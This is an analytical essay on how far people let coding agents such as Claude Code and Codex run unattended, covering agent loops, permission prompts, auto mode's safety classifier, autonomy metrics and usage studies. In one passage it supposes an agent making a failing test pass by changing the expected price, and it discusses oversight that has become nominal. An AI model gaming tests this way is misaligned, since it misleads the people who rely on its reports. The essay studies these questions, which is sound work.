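# Rising coding agent autonomy as evidence about broader delegation to AI

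## What does it mean for a coding agent to work unattended?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task by reading files, editing code and running commands in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. The programmer describes the job in ordinary language and the agent edits the project's files directly, whereas a chatbot would print a suggestion for the programmer to copy. Since late 2025, usage data from companies that sell these agents have shown programmers handing over larger tasks and, at the extreme, letting the agents run longer without stepping in. That could be an early sign of how people will delegate other work to AI, including research on AI itself, but it could also mostly reflect the peculiarities of programming or the default settings of a few products.

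### From prompt to finished change

Suppose a programmer maintains the checkout code of an online shop. Its tests are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. One test fails because the code charges $100 for a $100 basket that should cost $90 after a 10% discount. The programmer types "fix the failing tests". Anthropic's guide to Claude Code uses the same request as an example and lists six steps the agent might take: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit the code, and run the tests again to check the repair.

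A coding agent runs on a fairly simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's product. A program sends a language model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message such as "I corrected the discount calculation" and control goes back to the user.

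Engineers call the program around the model the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of the largest gains in reliability to changes in the harness rather than the model. So an agent may start to run longer because its harness improved, even if its model did not.

A turn is the work an agent does from one human message until it stops or someone stops it. The whole discount repair, whether it takes six steps or sixty, is one turn. If the programmer then writes "now round to the nearest cent", another turn begins, and a connected series of turns on one piece of work is a session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times a turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts. According to *Loop engineering*, Anthropic's guide for users, Claude stops when it judges the task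 complete or needs more context, so a turn can end normally with the bug still there.

### Where a person can step in

A programmer can require the agent to issue a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Manual mode Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The discount repair would probably require three approvals, for the first test run, the edit and the second test run. Users who find this tiresome can permanently allow particular commands, allow all file edits inside the project, or bypass nearly every prompt. Auto-approve is the general name for settings that let the agent act without permission prompts.

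In auto mode, by contrast, a classifier, itself a second AI model, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look risky. In current versions of Claude Code, new sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. A programmer can also ask for a plan first, in which case the agent explores the project and proposes changes but normally edits nothing until the programmer approves.

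During the turn, the programmer can press Escape to cancel the running command. They can also type a correction and let the agent carry on. Claude Code passes the message to the model within the same turn, as soon as the current commands finish, so an hour-long turn may contain several human corrections and still count as one turn in usage data. The agent may also stop by itself. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent that separately reports check-ins that a software rule forces and those that the model raises because it is unsure or faces a design choice.

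After the turn ends, the programmer can review the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and then accept the change, ask for another attempt or undo it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so file edits are easy to reverse. Those copies do not help if the agent has altered a remote database or pushed a change to the live shop. Passing tests do not guarantee that the code is correct, because an agent could make the failing test pass by changing the expected price to 100 dollars. With permission prompts off, a person would first see that change in the diff.

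*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, separately counts three kinds of oversight: the agent stops to ask, the user interrupts mid-turn, or the user objects after the turn ends. "Unattended" can mean that any of these is absent. Shukla and colleagues note that some developers want to see every edit, while others step in at milestones or look only at the final result. Someone who switches off all the prompts and then reads every changed line has left the run unattended but still reviewed the result.

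### Four things that all go by the name of autonomy

Researchers do not agree on a scale for autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, lists scales that grade the agent's performance, its role, or the role left to the user. Separating four quantities is more useful for interpreting usage data.

| What "autonomy" refers to | What one would measure | What can move it by itself |
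| --- | --- | --- |
| Run length | Minutes from the start of a turn to its end | A faster model; several agents working in parallel |
| Permission | Which actions go ahead without a person's approval | A new default setting |
| Decisions | Who chose the goal, the approach, the files and the code | A vaguer or more detailed prompt |
| Task size | How long the work would take a person, or what a freelancer would charge | A change in the jobs people bring |

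People often confuse an agent's permission to act alone with its ability to do so. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to operate without its user, and grades it by whether the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent has low autonomy on this scale if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined job. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need a manager's approval.

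Decisions are harder to observe because no button click records them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a classifier that reads a session, lists its meaningful decisions and attributes each to the user or to Claude. It separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). In the shop example, the programmer decided that the test should pass, and the agent decided nearly everything else.

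This is the sense of autonomy closest to delegation, which means handing over a task together with some of the decisions about how to do it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly points out that users who give vague instructions also give the agent discretion over how to carry them out. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero also include responsibility for the outcome in delegation. They treat a task's duration, its complexity, the freedom to choose sub-tasks and the amount of monitoring as separate dimensions. Outside programming, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues reached a similar view in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), based on a survey of American adults. Many respondents would let an AI do much of a task while they kept the final say.

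These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose the discount repair would take a person an hour, and an older model took twenty minutes with permission prompts on. A year later, the same programmer asks a newer, faster model to rebuild the whole discount system for three currencies, which would take a person two days. The programmer writes a two-page specification that sets the approach and the formulas, turns the prompts off, and gets the result in eight minutes. The task is larger and the permissions are looser, but the human has made a larger share of the decisions. The run is also shorter, so a chart of turn lengths would show autonomy falling.

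Anthropic acknowledges that its own measure, turn length, shows only the net result of opposing effects. Faster models and parallel helpers shorten turns, while more ambitious tasks lengthen them. The company also sells a setting that makes the same model write two and a half times as fast, so turns can get shorter even if the task and the user's trust stay the same. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, while Anthropic describes it as the joint result of the model, the user and the product. Anthropic's description is more useful for interpreting usage data, because telemetry (the data a product records automatically) captures the combined effect of all three.

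### The time horizon measures difficulty

The best-known yardstick for the size of task a model can manage is the time horizon, and its name invites a mistake. It comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, where Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. For most of its tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

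$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human expert, *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. The formula does not include the agent's own running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page of current estimates, says that a horizon is not how long an agent can act alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, and a better agent with a longer horizon might finish it in ten.

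A coding agent can also run for a long time while needing only a short time horizon, as when it spends all night on a queue of small, unrelated bugs. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

"Half the time" is an average over tasks on which the agent's success rate varies widely. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can tell those groups apart can rely on such an agent far more than the 50% suggests, but otherwise they have roughly even odds on a task of that length.

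METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, they have clear success criteria that software can score, and the humans who set the times start without knowing the project. METR (2026) notes that most human tasks lasting months involve collaboration, which its tasks do not. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who does the whole job independently. Comparing horizons with turn lengths is riskier still, because the horizon measures human working time on tests with nobody intervening, while turn length measures elapsed time in real use, where people interrupt and agents stop to ask questions. Anthropic presents both measures together but warns that they are not directly comparable.

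### Two inferences from unattended coding

Anthropic writes that what happens in Claude Code "may be a preview of where knowledge work is headed". A stronger version of this claim extends it to AI research, where delegation could speed up the development of AI itself. Evidence for the broader shift in knowledge work would be that lawyers, accountants or managers give agents larger pieces of work that isn't code, and check fewer of the steps as they gain experience. In AI research, it would be that scientists let agents choose experiments and interpret the results, as well as write the code that runs them.

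The inference from coding to broader delegation would look weak if delegation stalled wherever it takes much time or skill to tell whether the work is right. Anthropic calls it an open question whether other fields will follow software, since code is comparatively easy to test. Reversibility could matter too. Zheng and colleagues note that people can undo a coding agent's change to a code repository but may not be able to undo an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. Some apparent evidence of delegation beyond software would also prove little. For example, when a lawyer has Claude Code write a script that flags missing clauses in contracts, Anthropic's classifier files the session under legal occupations, although the delegated work is programming.

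The other inference is that people give agents more freedom because the agents have proved reliable enough to justify it. This requires calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on an agent more or less depending on how reliable it is on the task at hand. The inference would be supported if users loosened control on the kinds of task where the agent succeeds, tightened it after failures or before irreversible actions, and still caught serious mistakes with the checks they kept. Evidence against it would include users loosening control at the same rate whatever the agent's record, or a jump in freedom on the day a vendor changed a default.

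Permission prompts are hard to interpret as evidence, whether users keep them on or turn them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for the change partly on the grounds that users can fall into the habit of approving requests without reading them. If so, some of the earlier supervision was nominal oversight, meaning human checking that seldom finds or changes anything. Users who approved requests this way give up little control when they turn the prompts off, so their decision is poor evidence that they trust the agent more than before.

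Either inference could be true without the other. Programmers might trust their agents for good reasons that depend on having tests, in which case the habit would not spread to other kinds of work. Or people in other offices, with nothing like a test suite, might copy the habit of approving everything, and delegation would spread with less justification than it had in programming.

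## How much has unattended coding increased?

The best-known evidence that coding agents now work longer on their own comes from a tiny minority of turns. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed turns in all interactive Claude Code sessions, those in which a person and the agent exchange messages. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A programmer who sends 40 prompts a day would see a turn that long about once in five working weeks.

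The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, varying only between 40 and 55 seconds over the period, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. The increase came from the most ambitious users' most ambitious requests.

From mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat, and Anthropic gives it as about 42 minutes when comparing it with METR's time horizons. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. People returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks, and the user base doubled between January and mid-February. The newsletter Latent Space sees a rebound in the same chart after the release of the model Opus 4.6, although Anthropic's text mentions only the decline.

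Data from GitHub Copilot, a rival coding agent owned by Microsoft, give the holiday explanation some support. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) examined a week of Copilot activity in June. There were fewer sessions on the weekend, but they had roughly 27 to 33 model calls each, compared with 22 to 28 on weekdays. If free time lengthens agent runs in June, it probably did so over Christmas too, and part of the January peak may have been seasonal.

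### How newcomers can lower the figure

The doubling of the user base matters more, because it can move a percentile without anyone changing their habits. Suppose experienced users supply 25% of all turns and 0.4% of their turns run past 45 minutes, while newcomers almost never let a turn run that long. The share of all turns that exceed 45 minutes is then

$$0.25 \times 0.004 = 0.001$$

or one in a thousand, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes.

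Now enough newcomers arrive to cut the experienced users' share of turns to 12.5%, so only one turn in two thousand exceeds 45 minutes. The new 99.9th percentile is the length that 0.8% of the experienced users' turns exceed, since 0.125 × 0.008 = 0.001. If that length is 35 minutes, the chart falls by ten minutes even though every user behaves as before. If the experienced users had also doubled how often they let a turn run past 45 minutes, the chart would have stayed level despite the change.

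The fall after mid-January is therefore weak evidence that anyone gave their agents less autonomy. By the same reasoning, the earlier rise may understate how much experienced users changed, since Claude Code was gaining users quickly throughout the period. The flat median is ambiguous too, because new users with short requests could cancel out longer turns among everyone else. All of this assumes that newcomers start fewer long turns. That fits Anthropic's finding that newcomers auto-approve less often, but the study doesn't break turn length down by experience. Following the same users from month to month would address this problem.

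The closest available data come from Anthropic's own staff, a smaller and probably more stable group. Their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Because they work for the company that makes the product, the drop shows what was possible for well-informed users but is only weak evidence of how fast others followed.

### Who decides, and how much one prompt sets off

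A longer turn doesn't necessarily mean the person decided less. In a June 2026 study, Anthropic examined decisions directly in about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

The study's main text averages these shares over the whole seven months, so they show how people and the agent divided the work but not whether that division changed.

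The same limit applies to the number of actions per prompt. On average, each user message led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and about 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four turns. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and about one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

The number of actions Claude takes is only loosely related to how many decisions it makes. Claude still took about eight actions per turn where users made over 80% of the execution decisions themselves, and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Users the classifier rated as experts at their task got about 12 actions from each prompt, while novices got about five. A high action count is not a good measure of trust, because an expert's precise instruction can start a long chain of work while leaving few important choices to Claude.

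The jobs did get larger over the seven months. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% between October and April. The rise was 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so a shift between kinds of work doesn't explain the overall increase. Anthropic considers the prices too coarse to read as dollar amounts and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

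The study also excludes Claude Code when it runs through other companies' code editors, through Anthropic's software development kit, or in "headless" mode, where a user sends a single prompt from the command line. Much of this use is automated, with Claude Code embedded in a pipeline and no person in the conversation. Anthropic describes the excluded non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. The February turn lengths also cover only interactive sessions, so both studies omit the work that people are least likely to be watching.

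### Requests worth a day of human work

The rise is much steeper in OpenAI's data, though the measure is different. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists working with them, estimates how long an experienced person would need to do what Codex users asked for. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of active users in the sample who made at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The share with at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

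The sample consists of 0.1% of individual accounts, drawn at random from those whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. It therefore omits business accounts and users who opted out of training. The data for February and March 2026 are also incomplete, so the figures for the start and end of the period are more certain than those in between.

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, estimates from each user's request how many minutes of hands-on work the job would take a person without AI. The series therefore measures what people asked for, regardless of whether Codex succeeded. A request to rebuild a company's whole accounting system counts as very large even if the result is useless.

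To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues ran the classifier on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. This is decent evidence that the classifier can distinguish simple programming problems from hard ones. But contest problems are small and self-contained, so the test doesn't establish that the classifier can distinguish a four-hour job in a messy company codebase from an eight-hour one. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises readers to treat the thresholds as directional rather than exact.

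There is another possible distortion. One large request in a month is enough for a user to count, so the share would rise if people simply used Codex more. A rough calculation helps to separate heavier use from larger requests. Suppose that all users are alike and that each makes λ requests of a given size per month on average, at random. The share who make at least one is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

For that share to rise from 2.1% to 25.6%, λ has to grow about fourteenfold, from 0.021 to 0.296. For requests of an hour or more, λ only has to grow 2.8-fold, from 0.44 to 1.21. If people had just sent more of the same mix of requests, both would have grown by the same factor. On these assumptions, day-long requests became about five times as common relative to hour-long ones. Allowing for how much Codex use varies between users would shrink that fivefold figure, but heavier use alone probably can't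 explain the rise.

The 27% rise that one company found is compatible with the twelvefold rise that the other found, since the typical session can grow modestly while many more people try something very large once a month. In May 2026, the first request in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of work. People seem to assign the large task first and then send smaller corrections, which would help keep the median turn short even as people attempted larger tasks.

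### Several agents at once

Turn length doesn't capture the unattended work that comes from running agents in parallel. A person running five agents at once can watch at most one of them closely, even if every turn lasts only a minute. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex turns each user had running at the same time in the week before June 11, 2026, ignoring overlaps of less than 30 seconds.

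In a single week, only 10.7% of OpenAI's workers never ran more than one agent at once, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. Outside the company, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of those on business accounts never ran more than one at once, and most of the rest never ran more than two. Because these figures cover only one week, they don't show whether running several agents at once has become more common.

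The paper does have a trend for daily running time, which is the total length of all the turns a user starts in a day. Overlapping turns each count in full, so the total can exceed 24 hours. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. That was nearly 88% more than on April 7, which implies about 38 hours then. Running times lower in the distribution grew by a larger percentage, so the increase inside OpenAI wasn't confined to a few extreme users.

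Growth outside OpenAI was slower. The 99th percentile rose by about a quarter for business accounts and about half for individual ones, while the median user ran Codex only occasionally during the day. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI's workers are unusual because they face no usage limits, know the models well and are trained to use the product. Their habits may show where other workplaces are heading, or may only reflect working for a company that makes the agents and lets its staff use them for free.

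Running time is also ambiguous, because it grows if people send more short requests. The OpenAI figure counts silent gaps of up to 30 minutes, which could be slow tests. It excludes turns that run as part of a batch script, which Anthropic's studies also miss. Anthropic's June study found that Claude Code ran for an average of 20 hours a week per user, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison.

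In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson found that use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about once a month. This measures the volume of use, so it would rise just as fast if the researchers were reading every line of code.

### Do other logs show the same pattern?

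In three further datasets, most turns are also short and a few are extremely long, though these datasets are less useful for measuring change. The Copilot study is the largest, with 95.1 million turns from 3.2 million US users in the first week of June 2026. Liu and colleagues report a median turn of 63 seconds and a 90th percentile of about six and a half minutes. The mean is slightly higher than the 90th percentile because a small number of extremely long turns dominate it. The median turn contains a fractional number of model calls (4.5), which suggests that they averaged the turns in each session before taking the median, so the 63 seconds is only roughly comparable with Claude Code's 45 seconds.

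A group led from the University of Washington published logs of its members' own work in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). The logs cover 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The median request took 38 seconds, but one in a hundred took longer than 43.9 minutes. In Anthropic's data, only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long.

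Part of this tenfold difference probably reflects who the users are. A few dozen computer scientists who build software for running AI models are the sort of people who would give agents long jobs, like the experienced users in the worked example. Different definitions of a turn may also explain some of it. Anthropic counts a turn as over when Claude asks a question, whereas the TraceLab timings can include minutes the agent spends waiting for a person to answer.

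The other dataset comes from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' productivity. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry from the company's customers and reports a median duration of one minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The median isn't very informative, because the formula adds a minute to every duration, making one minute the lowest possible result.

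| Source | Users and period | Median turn | Long turns | Mean actions per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Interactive Claude Code users, October 2025 to February 2026 | About 45 seconds | 1 in 1,000 over 45 minutes at the January peak | About 10, from the June study |
| Liu and colleagues | 3.2 million US Copilot users, one week in June 2026 | 63 seconds | 1 in 10 over 6.5 minutes | 7.6 |
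| Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers, September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 1 in 100 over 43.9 minutes | 10.8 |
| Jellyfish Research | Jellyfish's customers, spring 2026 | 1 minute or less | 1 in 1,000 over 94 minutes | Not reported |
| *SWE-chat* | Open-source developers, 6,000 sessions | Not reported | Not reported | 5.6 |

The action counts agree fairly well, given how different the users are. The *SWE-chat* figure is its 355,000 tool calls divided by its 63,000 prompts. Each average comes from a very uneven distribution. In TraceLab, for example, half the requests involved two tool calls or fewer.

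Of these other sources, only Jellyfish tracks turn length over time, and its data only weakly support its conclusion that new models are increasing how long agents can run. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it started lower in mid-March, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. That looks like a burst of experimentation followed by a return to the old level. The data cover only a couple of months and one vendor's customers, but they give no sign that the longest turns kept getting longer in the spring of 2026.

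### Long turns and idle agents

Many long turns contain a lot of waiting. Jellyfish measures elapsed time, including time when the agent is idle. Its researchers looked at a small sample of the longest runs. One agent had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another merely checked something every ten minutes. In TraceLab, tools such as commands and tests took about 60% of the response time. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of tool time.

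*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, by the app developer Blahunka (2026), reports one long unattended run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours overnight. One agent managed the others, approving their plans and merging their work. The AI model was active for only 26% of that time. After changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features, so as agents get faster at this sort of work, they may spend less unattended time on each feature.

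An agent can also keep running because it is stuck. Liu and colleagues found that in about 9% of Copilot turns, tools failed repeatedly and the agent kept retrying by itself. These turns typically took 36 model calls, while the typical number for other kinds of turn ranged from one to nine. On a chart of actions per prompt, the stuck turns would look like the most autonomous ones.

An hour an agent spends waiting for tests counts in full when measuring how long people leave agents alone, because the agent could still have done something harmful at the end of it with nobody watching. But most of that hour should be left out when measuring how much work people delegate.

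Jellyfish's data suggest that people are absent for most of the time during the longest turns. In 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, the user was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of the shortest 90% of turns. Some of that difference arises because half a minute of typing fills much of a one-minute turn but almost none of a 90-minute one. The longest turns produced an average of 0.18 merged pull requests (changes accepted into a project's code), about eleven times the average for short turns. Still, at least four in five of the longest turns led to no merged change that Jellyfish could trace.

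### What rose and what remains unknown

People are clearly asking coding agents to do larger tasks, as measured by Codex requests and the estimated value of Claude Code sessions. Daily running time has risen among the heaviest Codex users and throughout OpenAI. The median length of a Claude Code turn stayed flat, while the longest turns nearly doubled in length up to January 2026. It is unclear what happened to the longest turns after that. Anthropic reports a decline, but data from Jellyfish's customers show a spike and no lasting change.

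The published figures are averages or snapshots, so it is unknown whether people hand over a larger share of the decisions than they did in 2025, or whether more users outside OpenAI run agents in parallel. The growth of non-interactive use is also unknown, and could be larger than any growth in the interactive data. There seems to be no newer public series of turn lengths, and a new one would be hard to compare with the old one because Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans on August 14, 2026. Longer turns after that date may reflect only the new setting.

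## Is the increase due to better models, growing trust or product settings?

Default settings can't explain why the longest Claude Code turns grew between October 2025 and January 2026, because Claude Code required approval by default in new sessions throughout those months. The remaining possible explanations are better models, users who trusted them more, and improvements elsewhere in the product.

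### Anthropic's case for a deployment overhang

In its February study, Anthropic argues that better models were only part of the cause. The longest turns grew steadily from late September to early January, with no visible jump when a new model came out. Anthropic would expect sharp jumps if autonomy depended purely on capability. It suggests that experienced users were also building trust and bringing more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. From this it infers a deployment overhang, meaning existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

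A smooth rise suggests that something besides capability was changing, but it doesn't follow that the models would have done well with more freedom. That depends on how the work turns out when people leave an agent alone for longer.

Anthropic has two pieces of evidence on whether there is an overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they are given. The first is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours. That is far longer than even extremely long turns in Claude Code, but time horizon and turn length measure different things. The second comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while they intervened less often. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Reassuringly, results didn't get worse as staff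 intervened less. But the same pattern would appear if the models had improved and staff had intervened less in response. In that case, autonomy was keeping pace with capability and there need not have been any overhang.

### How a jump could look like a slope

Anthropic's chart uses a seven-day average, which would spread a sudden jump over a week but not hide it. If a new model lengthened the longest turns by ten minutes overnight, the average would climb by about 1.4 minutes a day. That is about seven times as steep as the actual trend, which was roughly 20 minutes in 100 days, or 0.2 minutes a day.

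Slow uptake is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose two models come out six weeks apart, each adds ten minutes to the longest turns, and users adjust to each one gradually over six weeks. The longest turns would rise in a nearly straight line from 25 to 45 minutes over twelve weeks. Better models would have caused the whole increase, yet the chart would show no jump at either launch.

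There is some evidence for a delay of about this length. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, and University of Chicago economist Suproteem Sarkar studied developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that developers first used improved models for more work of the same difficulty, and began sending more complex requests only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, low-complexity messages grew by 22% and high-complexity ones by 68%. The researchers attribute the delay to the time developers need to discover what a new model can do and the time companies need to reorganise their work around it.

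The timing doesn't fit Anthropic's chart, though. Most of the growth in complex messages at Cursor's customers came in the last six weeks of the study, after the longest Claude Code turns had peaked. So the Cursor study makes it plausible that users respond to better models after a delay, but it doesn't show that this caused the rise in Anthropic's chart.

A delay of this kind also makes it harder to separate the effect of better models from that of growing trust. If a developer takes a month to find out that a new model can handle a database migration unsupervised, the new model caused the increase in autonomy through the developer's growing trust. During that month, the model could do more than the developer asked of it, a gap called a deployment overhang. This gap might never last longer than a few weeks after each release.

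An influx of newcomers after a launch or a faster new model could also hide a jump. The longest turns under Opus 4.7 started short, spiked and then fell back. Jellyfish Research suspects that newer models are more efficient and that users need time to find harder work for them. The first people to adopt a model are probably the most adventurous, so the decline may partly reflect ordinary users starting to use it.

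The smooth trend therefore rules out only the possibility that everyone adopts each model at once and immediately gives it longer jobs. It provides little evidence about how much of the rise came from better models.

### The same kind of work in two products

Comparing products is a more direct test, because the same model can be used in more than one of them. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, a report on how people use Claude, rated sessions by how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). It compared Claude Code with a combined group of ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks.

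Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown. The average gap was 0.37 points, and the gap for scripts and code snippets was 0.53. About a third of the average gap arose because people use Claude Code to produce different kinds of output. The rest, about 0.25 points, came from people delegating more on the same tasks. In the starkest example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

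Better models explain at most some of the gap. Opus, the more capable model family, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of the others. But among sessions that used Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. The Sonnet comparison doesn't appear to also control for the kind of output, so the gap could be smaller for the same model doing the same task.

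The comparison also doesn't show whether the difference comes from the product or its users. People who write blog posts in a programming tool are not typical bloggers. They may keep their drafts and style rules in files that the agent can read, or reuse a prompt they have refined over many earlier posts. They might also need only one prompt in a chat window if they could attach the same material.

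The same report contains a hint that the users do differ. Among survey respondents in similar occupations, women's share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than men's, and their share of sessions in which Claude completed a task with little input was 7.3 points lower. So people who favour Claude Code may also be readier to delegate. But using Claude Code could also make people delegate more.

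*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), a study by researchers at Perplexity and Harvard Business School, deals with this better by comparing each person's use of two Perplexity products, the answer engine Search and the agent Computer. The researchers found 10,000 cases in which the same person opened a session in each product with nearly identical words. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. Users stopped the run in 3.7% of Computer sessions and 3.4% of Search sessions.

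Here neither the user nor the opening request can explain much of the difference in running time. The size of the gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the pairs. They kept a Computer session only if the agent had used a tool for taking action, such as running code or creating a file. Some people may also have turned to Computer because they were dissatisfied with Search, and been more patient the second time.

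People stayed involved even though Computer ran longer than Search. They sent an average of 5.3 messages per Computer session, against 2.8 for Search, and Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions. The researchers take the similar stop rates as a sign that people largely trust the agent to finish. But a 26-minute run gives people far more time to stop it, so per minute of work they stopped Computer about forty times less often, which could reflect trust or could mean they weren't watching.

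These comparisons suggest that autonomy does not simply reflect what a model can do. They are weaker evidence that models could safely take on more. Perplexity's users showed dissatisfaction less often with Computer, after 1.3% of queries compared with 2.9%, but this was inferred from what they did next, so someone who never checked the result would have counted as satisfied.

### From asking first to auto mode

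By default, Claude Code originally required approval for every file edit and shell command. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of a new option, calls this default purposefully conservative and says it meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". The main alternative was to switch off nearly all the checks. Auto mode fell between these two options, and over the following months Anthropic made it the default for most users.

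| Date in 2026 | What changed | What a new session did if the user had chosen nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Auto mode arrived as an optional preview | Asked before edits and commands |
| August 14 | Auto mode became the default in Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans | Ran in auto mode on those plans, asked on others |
| By late September | The default spread to every Claude Code plan | Ran in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor |
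| Late October | Planned rollout to most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Ran in auto mode once the change reached the app |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) confirms that asking was still the default in late March. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported the August switch on the day it took effect. The wider default came with version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, and Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) described that default as already in place on September 28. Anthropic said in the October update to its August announcement that it would email enterprise account administrators before changing their organisations' default.

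According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, some sessions still start in Manual mode. These include sessions in organisations that use the product's configuration for American health-privacy law, and sessions with older models, such as Opus 4.5, that don't support auto mode. The exception for older models could mislead anyone who compares models, because a user who moves from Opus 4.5 to a newer model may get a new permission setting at the same time. Longer turns afterwards might have nothing to do with the model being better.

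According to its documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Since a question ends a turn, this nudge alone lengthens turns. It probably also shifts some decisions from the user to Claude, which has to decide what it would otherwise have asked about.

### Why the new default breaks the series

Before August 2026, someone had to choose to let Claude Code run without approval prompts. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the rate passed 40% by about 750 sessions. The company interprets this as a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that part of the rise may come from users eventually configuring the product to their liking.

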